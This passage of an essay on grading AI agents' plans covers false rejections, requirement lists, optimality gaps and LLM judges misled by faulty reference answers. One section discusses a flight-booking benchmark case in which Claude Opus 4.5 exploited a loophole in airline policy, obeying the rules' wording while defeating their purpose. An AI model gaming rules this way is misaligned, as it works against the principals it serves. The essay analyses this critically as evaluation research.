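If an agent's plans are valid with probability *a*, a reference with coverage *c* lowers its score by *a*(1 − *c*). At 80% coverage, an agent with 50% valid plans loses 10 points and one with 90% valid plans loses 18. False rejections make up about one in six of the weaker agent's recorded failures (10 of 60) and nearly two in three of the stronger agent's (18 of 28).

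If the reference accepts the same share of each agent's valid plans, the scores still rank the agents correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the better agent also plans less conventionally, because the reference may then accept a smaller share of its valid plans. For example, an agent scores 64 if 80% of its plans are valid and the reference accepts 80% of those. A better agent, with 90% valid plans, scores only 63 if the reference accepts 70% of them.

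Coverage might fall as agents improve, because a stronger agent can find valid routes that the reference doesn't include. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing an agent with a single path inherently penalizes legitimate exploration, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Coverage might also rise, because a stronger agent may be more likely to know the standard procedure and follow it.

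The OSWorld results allow a rough comparison with a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which Cui and colleagues also tested. They state the number of false rejections only for Claude, but the number for UI-TARS can be calculated from the precision and recall of eight verifiers, which they measured against both the scripts and the human verdicts. The table gives ranges because the result varies between verifiers, though it should be the same for all of them.

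| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that the scripts passed | 202 of 361 (56%) | 81 of 361 (22%) |
| Successful runs after human review | 236 (65%) | 102 to 111 (28–31%) |
| Points lost to false rejections | 9 | 6 to 8 |
| Share of successful runs rejected | 14% | 21–27% |
| Share of recorded failures that were successes | 21% | 8–11% |

Claude lost slightly more points, as expected from the formula, because it had more successful runs that could be rejected. But the scripts rejected a smaller share of those runs, so these figures don't support the idea that coverage falls as agents improve. Two agents on one benchmark are too few to establish whether it does, especially as the reviewers' counts for the weaker agent are uncertain.

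Coverage may be lower for an agent with unusual habits, such as a preference for replicas. A team that suspects this can ask an expert to judge a sample of each agent's plans without seeing the reference, then calculate coverage separately for each agent.

### The flight booking that failed

Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test by finding a loophole. The test comes from τ²-bench, where agents have to follow the airline's written policy. The failure may have been a false rejection, since Anthropic says the model "actually came up with a better solution for the user".

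A good argument for this view is that the agent has only the written policy to go by. If the policy permits every step, the plan breaks none of the task's constraints and is valid. A grader that fails such a plan penalizes the agent for not guessing an unwritten rule.

The counterargument is that the agent was working for the airline. A loophole often combines two rules that make sense separately. For example, an airline might forbid changes to its cheapest tickets but let any customer upgrade, and allow changes after an upgrade. An agent that upgrades a ticket only to change the flight has obeyed both rules but defeated the purpose of the first. The customer is better off, but the airline may not be. A human employee who was unsure would probably ask a supervisor. Loopholes also matter more when an agent handles thousands of bookings, because a loophole it offers to everyone becomes, in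 effect, the airline's policy.

The same habit could be dangerous in the migration. Suppose the rule forbids changing the only copy of the customer data. An agent could restore last month's backup beside the live database, point out that there are now two copies, and migrate the original. This would follow the rule's wording, but a failed migration would still lose a month of records. Most engineers would want a grader to reject that plan.

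Anthropic's reading is also more flattering to its own model. But the contrary reading doesn't show that the τ²-bench grader works well. If the grader failed the agent because its result differed from the expected one, it would also have failed a valid solution with a different result, so its verdict was at best right by luck.

Whether this was a false rejection depends on what the airline wants, which is for the policy's owner to decide. Until the owner decides, it's safer to leave such a case out of the error count than to treat it as proof that the grader is too strict. After that, the task should say whether agents may use gaps in the rules.

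### Does leaving the usual path cause failure?

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) argues that agents that depart from the usual solution succeed less often than those that follow it, and that the departure itself causes the failures. If so, a mismatch with the reference is at least some evidence against a plan.

The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Lee analyzed 7,003 trajectories from 22 models, which had attempted each of 108 tasks up to three times. The analysis has three steps:

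1. *Build a consensus.* For each task, Lee lists the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. When scoring a model, Lee leaves out all runs by models from the same family, so that a model can't help to define its own standard.
2. *Measure adherence.* A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the consensus, divided by the number of different tools in either. If the consensus has three tools and a run uses two of them plus one other, its adherence is 2/4, or 0.5. The order of the steps doesn't count.
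3. *Compare a model with itself.* In 515 cases, the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task. In 488 of them, there were enough successes by other families to build a consensus. The model and the task are the same on both sides of each comparison, so neither can explain the difference.

Adherence was 0.060 higher on average in the successful runs (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The result holds up under several checks, such as adjusting for run length and leaving out tools that are obvious from the task. This is counter-evidence, because it means a departure from the common solution carries some information about whether a run succeeds.

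Adherence to the consensus is weak evidence about any single run, though. Successful runs were closer to the consensus than failed ones in 59.8% of cases, and equally close or further away in the rest. Even models that succeeded on all three attempts had an average adherence of only 0.665. A grader that failed every run that clearly departed from the consensus would reject many successful runs.

The causal claim is weaker than the correlation. Lee treats the three attempts as a natural experiment because they differ only by chance. But chance affects everything in a run, not just the choice of tools. An agent that misreads a spreadsheet early on may call unusual tools while trying to make sense of the data, and may also give a wrong answer. Making it use the usual tools wouldn't correct the misreading. Lee acknowledges that the study can't rule out such a hidden cause.

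Unusual tool choices could also be a result of trouble in the run rather than its cause. Successful and failed runs show no clear difference in adherence during the first half. The gap is 0.015 after three quarters of the run and 0.039 at the end, so more than half of it appears in the last quarter. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, in which each unusual step makes the next more likely. But the timing fits the reverse explanation at least as well, because an agent that is already failing will often try one tool after another.

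Some of the gap may come from how Lee measures adherence. In one example, the consensus consists of three tools, for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task done. The failed run makes the same choices as the successful one for five steps, then switches to a different way of fetching web pages and ends 32 calls later without writing the file. Since the task required the file, not using the writing tool is the failure itself rather than its cause. Similarly, a run that stops before the agent declares the task done has lower adherence because it didn't finish.

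Lee's evidence for drift is that a call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual when the previous call was unusual. The increase is 24.7 points in failed runs, but it is also 20.7 points in successful ones. Much of it may come from valid routes that need the same uncommon tool several times in a row.

Lee also estimates that a monitor that restarts the third of runs with the lowest adherence three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has run this monitor, and the estimate assumes that a restarted run will reach the adherence of a successful one. A restart is just another attempt, and attempts in the 515 mixed cases succeeded about 49% of the time, so roughly half of the estimated gain is a safer guess. For future work, Lee proposes a direct test that would split runs at that point, steer one copy toward the usual tools and leave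 the other alone.

The results are even less useful for judging a plan before anyone carries it out. Lee compared tools that agents had called, and a plan doesn't show what problems the agent will run into later. Early choices didn't predict the outcome either. When a model started the same task with different tools on different attempts, the runs with the less common first tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, about as often as the rest. So an unusual first step is a reason to read the plan more closely, but not to fail it.

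## Grading when several plans are valid

Experts don't have time to read every plan that departs from the reference, so a grader should recognize as many valid alternatives as it can by itself. Seven main methods can help it do this. Some broaden the reference, for example by adding more plans, and others use the reference for something other than matching steps. Candidate C is a hard test for all of them because it protects the data but shares only two steps with R.

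### Writing several references

The most obvious remedy is to write several valid plans, compare the candidate with each of them and use the best score.

A model can produce some of the extra plans. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) expanded GTA, a benchmark with one correct run for each request, into a larger set called Meta-GTA. They gave GPT-4o a correct run with numbered steps and asked for every order that would still lead to the right answer. GPT-4o could use only the tools already in the run and had to keep all the dependencies between them. If one step reads the text in a photo and another describes a second photo, either can come first, but a calculation that uses both results has to come after them. Three models then checked the runs, and Kim and colleagues kept only those that all three accepted. A person who checked a sample agreed with about 99% of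 the models' verdicts.

The reordered runs also show how much order alone can affect a grader's scores. Kim and colleagues took correct runs that solved the same request without waste and differed only in the order of their tool calls. An ideal grader would give every run 100 points. PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the state before it, gave them an average of 77 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, with a standard deviation of 10. Kim and colleagues' new grader gave them an average of 99, with a standard deviation of about 1. It needs no reference. It stores the result of every tool call and uses a model to identify which results the final answer needed, so the order makes little difference.

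Reordering R's steps can't produce C, because C needs different steps. GPT-4o would produce only two references, R and A, if it used the dependencies that R's author wrote down. Someone would have to think of C and write it separately. Kim and colleagues' grader doesn't use references because they consider it prohibitively expensive to write down every valid run.

One structure can also store many acceptable paths. According to *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how directly agents reach a goal, the benchmark CORE represents each task as an automaton, a map of states in which each tool call leads to the next state. Paths that begin the same way can share their first part. This saves space, but it saves people little thought because they still check the set of paths by hand.

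A grader with several references should compare the candidate with each one separately. If it pools steps from its references, it could give full marks to a plan that sets up a replica to receive every change and then migrates the original. Each step occurs in a valid plan, but if the migration fails, the replica may copy the damage.

### Fixing only the necessary order

A *partial order* is a set of steps with a list of pairs in which one step must come before the other. A candidate passes if it contains all the steps and puts every listed pair in the right order. Four pairs are enough to cover all 20 valid orders of the two three-step chains in the earlier example. Unlike edge F1, this check doesn't penalize a plan for fixing the order of steps that the list leaves unordered.

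For the migration, the corrected pairs form a single chain: enter maintenance mode, back up, migrate, check the row counts, lift maintenance mode, notify users. This chain accepts A and rejects R and B. If the plan also had a step for drafting the message to users, that step could go in any of six places, since it only has to come before the message goes out. A team would need six reference plans to cover all of these orders, but could cover them with a partial order by adding one pair.

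The right pairs are hard to find. Comparing successful runs helps, because if two runs put the same steps in opposite orders, the order may not matter. But suppose one engineer follows R and another follows A, and both migrations go smoothly. The comparison would suggest that the backup and the shutdown can come in either order, which is the mistake in R. Conversely, if every run has the steps in the same order, that may just be the habit of the people who did the work.

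A missing pair can also let one step undo another. For example, if the plan includes emptying the backup folder to free disk space and the author lists no pairs for this step, the partial order allows an agent to make a backup, delete it and start the migration. To find such gaps, an engineer can read a few randomly generated orders that the pairs allow.

A partial order still requires the same steps, so it rejects C. The author could add a rule such as "either steps 1 and 2, or a replica", but would again have to think of the replica first.

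### Milestones and forbidden events

*ToolSandbox* (2024), a set of 1,032 conversational tasks with 34 tools, specifies only the key events in a task: *milestones*, which must happen, and *minefields*, which must not. The milestones form a graph, so some can come in any order while others must follow earlier ones. In one example, the agent must search the contacts and reach another milestone, in either order, before it sends a message. It can take other steps in between.

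A milestone can still be too specific. If an agent finds the phone number it needs in an earlier message, it has no reason to search the contacts, so it would miss the milestone for that search even though it sends the right message to the right person. It's usually better to describe the result, such as "the agent has the right number", than the tool call that normally produces it. In the migration example, C would miss the milestone "the agent calls the backup tool" but meet "there is a second copy of the data". A useful minefield for the migration is "the structure of the only copy changes", which B would trigger.

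*ToolSandbox* grades what an agent did, and its tasks take only 3.8 tool calls on average. Grading a plan requires predicting from its steps whether each event will happen. Sun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro do this when they tested whether better plan grades lead to better outcomes. It saw the milestones, which the agents didn't, and used them to criticize the agents' plans. After one revision, the average score of the executed runs rose by 3.4 to 5.5 points, depending on the agent's model. The criticism evidently helped, but the final scores were based on the same milestones. If a milestone wrongly excluded a valid route, revising a plan to include that milestone would still have counted as an improvement.

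Minefields cover only the disasters that their author thought of. If nobody lists lost sign-ups as a forbidden event, R passes.

### Turning the reference into requirements

The reference plan's author wrote down a reason for each step, and these reasons can become a list of requirements. Each requirement describes what a step achieves, not how. The author marks each one as essential or optional, and a plan passes if it meets all the essential ones. The optional ones can help to choose between plans that pass.

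| Requirement | A | B | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recoverable data* (essential): until the new structure passes its check, there is a copy that the migration can't damage | Yes, the backup | **No** | Yes, the original | Yes, the backup |
| *No lost writes* (essential): users' changes reach every copy that the company may end up using | Yes, users can't change anything after the backup starts | Yes, users can't change anything during the work | Yes, the replica receives new writes | **No**, the backup misses changes made before the shutdown |
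| *Verified result* (essential): a check would reveal missing records before users rely on the new structure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Users told* (essential): users hear when the work is done | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *No outage* (optional): users can keep working | No | No | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail | Pass | **Fail** |

A and C pass and B fails, although C looks the least like R. None of the similarity measures could produce this result. The list also reveals the fault in the reference.

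A plan must meet every essential requirement to pass. B and R each meet three out of four, so a grader that averaged the results would give both plans 75%, which is too high for a plan that can lose customer records.

R fails the list only because "no lost writes" comes from the task. If the author had just reworded R's steps as "there is a backup before the migration" and "maintenance mode is on during the migration", R would have passed and C would have failed both. It's therefore best to draft the list from the reference, compare the draft with the task, and then grade the reference with the list. If the reference fails, either the reference or the list is wrong.

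This list still needs a fifth essential requirement, that users end up working on the new structure. A, B, C and R all meet it. Without it, an agent could meet the other four by shutting users out, making a backup, counting the rows and telling users that the work is done, without migrating anything. Submitting deliberately useless plans is a good way to find such omissions.

A grader also has to judge whether a plan meets each requirement. A model judge that sees no step called "back up" may not recognize that C's original database serves the same purpose. Whether row counts are enough is also debatable, because they would not reveal a migration that kept every record but scrambled the addresses. More specific wording would reduce disagreements between graders but exclude more valid plans. For example, "There is a backup file" is easy to check, but it rules out C.

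Scripts can check trips against TravelPlanner's similar list of requirements, but most requirements for a migration need a person or a model to reason about the steps. A team should have two people apply its own list to the same plans before relying on it.

### Using the reference to measure cost

A reference can also show how much a good plan should cost. Plans with completely different steps can cost the same, so this measure doesn't favor a particular route. The *optimality gap* is

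(plan cost − optimal cost) / optimal cost

A gap of 0 means that no plan is cheaper, and a gap of 0.25 means that the plan costs 25% more than necessary.

The grader has to check first that the plan is valid. Otherwise B, with five steps, would score better than A, with six, because B is shorter only by leaving out the backup. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the optimality gap only for plans that the validator VAL accepted.

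They tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which an agent rearranges stacks of labeled blocks. Their standard tasks are simple enough that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. The agent needs two actions to move each block that covers a target block, and two to put each target block in place, except the lowest, which stays where it is. If three target blocks in separate stacks have one, two and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × (1 + 2 + 3) + 2 × 2 = 16 actions. A valid plan with 20 actions has a gap of 4/16, or 25%.

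In a harder version, each stack contained two target blocks. Gemini solved about 58% of these tasks, the same as in the standard version, so the success rate showed no difference. But it found an optimal plan for only 10% of them, compared with 21%, and its valid plans cost about 25% to 35% more than necessary. (The text also describes the successful plans in the standard version as strictly optimal, which doesn't fit with 58% solved and 21% solved optimally.)

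Planning programs don't always produce optimal plans. Bohnet and colleagues also tested LAMA, a planner that gives up the guarantee of an optimal plan for speed. As the number of target blocks grew, it either failed or produced increasingly inefficient plans. A planner that does guarantee optimal plans couldn't solve any task within 60 seconds. If LAMA's plan were the reference, a good candidate could easily have a negative gap just because the reference was poor.

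*DetourBench* gets exact minimums by keeping its tasks small enough for an exhaustive search. An agent has to find records, follow the links in them and then take the right final action. Each access to a record or action counts as 1. A program explores every state an agent could reach and finds the fewest accesses needed to succeed.

The same search can measure how far a failed run was from success. Let *L* be the minimum for the whole task, *C* the number of accesses the agent made, and *r* the minimum number still needed when it stopped. The detour is

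(*C* + *r* − *L*) / *L*

For a successful run, *r* is 0 and the detour equals the optimality gap. If the minimum is 12 and an agent succeeds after 15 accesses, its detour is 3/12, or 25%. If it stops after 15 accesses and still needs three more, its detour is 6/12, or 50%. An agent that irreversibly commits to a wrong answer gets no detour score, because no further work could make the run succeed. Those cases go into a separate count.

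Five models attempted 25 longer tasks three times each, for a total of 375 runs. Their success rates ranged from 58.7% to 96.0%. In successful runs, the minimum number of accesses was on average 80% to 89% of the number the agent used, and ranking the models by this share gave a different order than ranking them by success rate. On eight tasks, every model succeeded every time, yet the share differed by 7 to 19 percentage points between models. In 95 of the 99 failed runs, the agent used up its budget of one and a half times the minimum, and half of those 95 runs ended within three accesses of the goal.

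A detour isn't necessarily a mistake. The search program has full information about the environment, while the agent has to discover it. If three customer records look alike, the program opens the right one first, but a careful agent may have to open all three. *DetourBench* makes the necessary evidence part of every successful route, so the program can't skip it, but the program can still go straight to the right record. In the migration, an engineer who checks the disk space before starting would have a one-step detour whenever there turned out to be enough space, though it would be foolish to discourage that check.

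If the minimum path length can't be calculated, efficiency can be measured against a hand-written set of acceptable paths, but this is a weaker basis than a known minimum. CORE divides the length of an acceptable path by the length of the agent's path, using the longest acceptable path that isn't longer than the agent's. The measure is undefined if the agent finds a path shorter than any in the set, even though this may be when the agent has done best.

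Teams can also compare the costs of different agents' plans. Sun and colleagues gave each tool a price, then added some cheaper tools that combined several steps and some overpriced ones as traps. They instructed the judge to accept any valid plan that was cheaper than the reference. On the tasks that all five models solved, Gemini 3 Pro's plans cost 12.9 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 16.2. Without the minimum possible cost, these averages don't show how much either model could have saved.

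The ranking can depend on what counts as cost. C causes much less downtime than A, but it could take more disk space or more of the engineers' hours.

### Showing the reference to a judge as an example

A model judge can be given the reference and told not to require a match. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this in *Open Grounded Planning*, where they describe their reference as one possible way to do a task. Their largest source is wikiHow, a website of everyday instructions. They gave ChatGPT the task, the reference and the candidate, and asked which plan was better on completeness, feasibility and relevance. They repeated each comparison with the plans in the opposite order, because models can favor a plan for its position.

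A valid plan can still lose to the reference plan. If an agent's plans are exactly as good as the references, they should win about half the comparisons, so a competent agent could score 50%. A bad plan can also win if the reference is worse. Guo and colleagues measured relative quality, which is useful for comparing models but doesn't show whether a company should approve a plan.

Sun and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to check the candidate plan for "Solvability," not "Similarity". If the plan takes a fundamentally different approach from the reference, the judge has to work out why it differs and whether the approach is sound. The judge then looks separately for six kinds of error, such as a missed subtask or a broken constraint. A different order of steps counts as a logical error only if it causes a real problem, such as a step needing a result that isn't available yet.

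In one test, people identified 54 valid plans that differed from the reference and 213 that followed it. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 92.6% of the plans that differed and 98.1% of those that followed the reference, rejecting four in each group. The difference suggests some remaining bias toward the reference, but with so few rejections it could also be chance.

These percentages don't measure how well a judge rejects bad plans, because all 267 plans were valid. A judge that accepted everything would score 100%. The last column comes from a larger test with 720 human verdicts. The counts for that test are derived from the precision and recall that Sun and colleagues report.

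| Judge | Valid alternatives accepted | Valid conventional plans accepted | Wrong answers accepted in the larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 of 54 | 209 of 213 | 44 of 307 |
| GPT-5 | 52 of 54 | 192 of 213 | 28 of 307 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51 of 54 | 204 of 213 | 114 of 307 |

Claude accepted one more valid alternative than Gemini did, but it also accepted 37% of the wrong answers, compared with Gemini's 14%. Claude may accept unusual plans partly because it is lenient in general. A team that compared the two only by how many valid alternatives they accepted could easily pick Claude. GPT-5 accepted the most valid alternatives and the fewest wrong answers, but it rejected about 10% of the conventional plans.

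The reference seems to help even though the judge doesn't have to follow it. In the larger test, Gemini's agreement with people fell from 92.2% to 80.8% when it graded without a reference. It accepted 96 wrong answers instead of 44 and rejected 42 right ones instead of 12. Giving the judge a reference it doesn't have to follow is probably the most practical remedy for a team that has references but no time to turn them into requirements. If the reference is faulty, though, the judge may repeat the error in its grading (see "Using a language model to judge against the reference").

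### Adapting the reference to the candidate

The last remedy is to write a new reference for each candidate. *RevisEval* (2024), a method for grading written text, has a language model revise the text under evaluation and uses the revised version as the reference. For a plan, the model would correct only the errors, and the grader would compare the agent's plan with the corrected one.

This could work well on the migration. The model would make no corrections to C, so C would match its reference perfectly. It would add a backup to B, and comparing B with the corrected version would show that the backup is missing.

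But the reference is no longer independent of the agent's plan. The agent scores higher when the model misses flaws in the plan. For example, if the model doesn't detect that B has no backup, B will get nearly full marks. The model may also add a backup to C by default, and C will then lose marks for leaving out a step it doesn't need.

In effect, the model that revises the plan is the grader, and the comparison only counts its corrections. A team using this method should test the reviser on plans with known faults. Given B, the reviser should add a backup, and given R, it should move the backup to after the shutdown. Giving the reviser an independent reference or a list of requirements also helps, so that it doesn't start from the agent's plan alone.

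### The alternatives that nobody recognizes

Suppose a fourth agent submits plan D. It adds new tables beside the old ones, has the application write to both, copies the old records across, compares the two sets, switches the application to the new tables and notifies users. Engineers sometimes migrate databases this way, and the old tables stay intact until the end.

A set of references accepts D only if it includes D, and a partial order based on R rejects it. Under the requirements list, the result depends on whether the grader counts the old tables as a copy that the migration can't damage, and a careful grader might hesitate because they are in the same database as the new ones. A model judge may accept D because it works, or it may favor the backup because the reference uses one. Measuring cost helps only after something else has established that D is valid.

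Each remedy accepts only the alternatives that its author or judge can recognize. Someone writing several references has to think of D in advance, while someone applying a list of requirements only has to understand D when they see it, which is usually easier.

Tests of graders have the same limit. Sun and colleagues used 54 alternatives that human annotators recognized as valid. If an agent had proposed a sound alternative that the annotators didn't understand, they would have marked it wrong, and a judge that agreed with them would have been scored as correct.

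A team can get its grader to recognize more valid plans over time by having an expert read some of the plans it rejects. The expert adds any valid approach to the references or clarifies the requirement that excluded it. The team then has to regrade every agent, as after any correction. The rejected plans should come from several agents, or the references will gradually become tailored to just one of them.

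## Using a language model to judge against the reference

A language model can usually recognize the same step described in different words, which is the main reason for using one to compare plans written in ordinary language.

Krumdick and colleagues publish a typical prompt for such a judge. It contains a question, a reference answer and the answer to grade, along with the statement "The reference answer is always correct." The model has to compare the two answers, identify mistakes and finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect" in a fixed format that a script can read. To grade a plan, a team would replace the question with the task and the reference answer with the reference plan.

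The reference makes the job easier because the judge can compare plans instead of solving the task. A judge that sees only B has to realize that a failed migration would leave the company with nothing to restore. A judge that also has R will notice the missing backup when it compares the steps. It then only has to decide whether the omission matters, which is still the hard part for C.

A reference can also supply facts the judge can't get any other way. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from an assistant that answers questions using retrieved passages. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages didn't settle the question. A judge given only this reply found no error in three attempts. When given the passages as well, it found that one listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

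A better judge doesn't make up for missing facts. Kumar and colleagues had three models check claims, with and without documents to check them against. The models' prices differ by a factor of 10 or more. Without the documents, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the documents, the worst model reached 0.775.

Most of the evidence on how references affect language model judges comes from question answering. A correct reference probably helps a judge grade plans too, since working out a plan is often at least as hard as answering an exam question, but the exact figures don't carry over. An answer that contradicts a correct reference is usually wrong, whereas a plan can differ from the reference in most of its steps and still be valid, so studies of question answering probably understate how often a reference leads a judge to reject a valid plan.

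### What a correct reference adds

To measure how much a judge depends on its reference, Krumdick and colleagues had six models answer 200 questions. They wrote 160 new questions about business and finance and took the other 40 from MT-Bench, after correcting its 15 faulty references. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13% that got no clear verdict.

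In one test, the judge had to pick the better of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. It judged every pair once in each order, and a pair counted as a tie if the judge changed its choice. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with people, measured by Cohen's kappa. Some of the figures changed in the April 2026 version, which gives the result for all questions only in a chart.

| Questions | Version | No reference | Self-generated reference | Human-written reference |
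|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Earlier | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Those GPT-4o had answered correctly | Earlier | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| | April 2026 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Those GPT-4o had answered wrongly | Earlier | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| | April 2026 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

The gain from self-generated references in the first row comes entirely from questions that GPT-4o could answer. On the others, its own reference was wrong, and kappa was lower than without a reference in both versions, though the drop may be chance because the margins of error in the earlier version are 0.15 or more. A human-written reference raised kappa to at least 0.80 on the same questions.

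An average over all tasks can hide a judge's failures on the hard ones, which may be the tasks where a company most wants a second opinion.

Deciding whether a single plan can go ahead is more like the study's other test, in which the judge marked one answer as correct or incorrect. In the April 2026 version, GPT-4o's kappa over all questions was 0.47 without a reference, 0.52 with a reference it wrote itself and 0.68 with a human-written one. On the questions it had answered wrongly, the figures were 0.16, 0.13 and 0.81. With a second set of prompts, they were 0.10, 0.10 and 0.67, so the pattern doesn't depend on the exact wording.

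Krumdick and colleagues also argue that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with references it wrote itself. This held when judges saw one answer at a time, with the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reaching a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references and GPT-4o reaching 0.52 with its own. But when the judges had to choose between two answers, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Qwen 0.56 in the earlier version.

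Even the weakest judge did better than a simple measure of similarity. A program that picks whichever answer is closer in meaning to the human-written reference reached a kappa of 0.38 at best in the earlier version. With the same references, the weakest judge reached 0.50 and the strongest 0.87.

The figures for human-written references are probably too favorable. The people who graded the answers had the same references as the judge and were told to treat them as correct, so some of the agreement between the judge and the people comes from sharing references. This matters little when a finance question has one right answer and the reference contains it, but it could matter a lot for plans, because engineers and a judge who all graded against R could agree perfectly and all be wrong about A. The engineers should therefore grade without seeing R.

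### Following a wrong reference

Krumdick and colleagues then varied the quality of the reference. For this comparison, they used only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that they could include its human-verified answers as references.

| Reference | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
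| None | 0.46 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the first two rows may be due to chance. Whether a reference is correct seems to matter more than who wrote it, which would support having a model draft references and an expert check them. But a plan is harder to check than the answer to a finance question, because two steps that are each fine on their own may be in the wrong order.

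People created the subtly wrong references by editing the human-written ones to reach a false conclusion in the same style. These references did more harm than irrelevant ones. A judge can easily notice that a reference is about something else, but it mostly accepted the false conclusions and marked correct answers wrong.

R is a subtly wrong reference, a sensible-looking plan with one flaw. If the prompt tells a judge that R is always correct, the judge may well fail A for making the backup after the shutdown. It will also pass any plan that repeats R's mistake. The study hardly tests this second error, because a wrong answer will rarely contain the same mistake that somebody edited into the reference. An agent and whoever writes the reference plan are more likely to make the same mistake, especially a common one like R's.

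Judges sometimes don't follow a wrong reference. One edited reference wrongly described retirement accounts as insurance. GPT-4o listed the inaccuracies in the reference and passed the correct answer, even though the prompt stated that the reference couldn't be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

### Ignoring the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem. They replaced the correct references for four sets of factual questions with false ones, which they gave to 13 judges. They counted a judge as right if it accepted answers that agreed with its reference and rejected those that didn't, even if the reference was false.

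In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The correct answer is Shere Khan, but both the reference and the answer being graded give Bing Russell. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and marked the answer incorrect.

The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. When Lee and colleagues replaced each reference with a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. This was because GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, not because it was guessing. The rules of the test required it to accept answers that agreed with the false reference, but it rejected 86% of them. It also rejected most of the true answers, which was correct under those rules.

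Judges were more likely to accept a faulty reference if its error was plausible, such as saying that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. GPT-4o's accuracy with references like this was 77.1%. Errors in reference plans are usually plausible too, because few engineers would write a plan that makes no sense.

Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the judges ignored references that conflicted with what they had learned in training. A judge's accuracy was almost the same when its own wrong answer replaced the true one as the reference. The judges also followed references more closely on facts that change quickly, where they had less reason to be confident.

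For plans, this suggests that a judge will readily grade by a reference that depends on the size of the company's disk, but may not grade by one that goes against common practice. Suppose the reference is C, which is valid but has no backup step, and an agent also proposes C. A judge that has learned that a backup should precede every migration could fail the agent's plan, even though it matches the reference.

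Rewording the prompt helped only partly. With random replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy had dropped by 48.7 points. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points, but asking the model to reason step by step increased it to 66.2. For plausible errors, however, step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over several attempts cut the drop from 22.0 points to 11.8.

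### Does a more capable judge help?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as judges become more capable. They base this mainly on the number of parameters, a measure of a model's size. Their results on SciQ with random replacements support a narrower conclusion:

| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | With a false reference | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 42.3 |
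| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 |

Of the older Qwen models, the larger one did worse, but size isn't the same as capability. GPT-5, the most capable judge tested, lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions with either kind of replacement, so the problem had almost disappeared. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer judges may do as well, though a team should test its own.

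Training a model to reason seems to be part of the explanation, because the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. It can't be the whole explanation, since the small reasoning model still lost 40 points. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many ways that OpenAI hasn't published, so its result doesn't show which change was responsible.

The small reasoning model made a different kind of mistake from GPT-4o. It accepted 93% of the answers that agreed with a false reference, but also 76% of the true answers that contradicted one. Lee and colleagues count accepting those true answers as an error, but someone who unknowingly grades with a false reference would want the judge to accept them.

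GPT-5's result is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The researchers used a plausible false answer as a reference only if all 13 judges had recognized it as wrong when asked. GPT-5 still graded by these references with 98.1% accuracy on SciQ, so a judge like this gives no protection against a faulty reference. A more capable judge may solve the problem of ignored references, but someone still has to check that the references are right.

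Krumdick and colleagues therefore count a judge as correct when it overrules a false reference, while Lee and colleagues count this as a failure. Lee's definition makes sense if the reference is more up to date than the judge, or if it states a rule that the company is free to set. It doesn't make sense for a question of fact on which the reference could be wrong, such as whether a backup will contain every customer.

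Three cases from the migration show what a plan grader needs:

| Reference | Plan to grade | Right verdict | A judge that only follows the reference | A judge that only follows common practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | Fail | Pass | Pass, since R's mistake is a common one |
| R | A | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| C | C | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Each of these judges gets one case right by relying on the reference or on habit. To get all three right, a judge has to work out what would happen to the customer data if someone carried out the plan. These cases also make a quick test for a new judge.

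### When the reference is one answer among many

A correct reference can also mislead a judge. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer, but not on news summaries, where many versions are acceptable.

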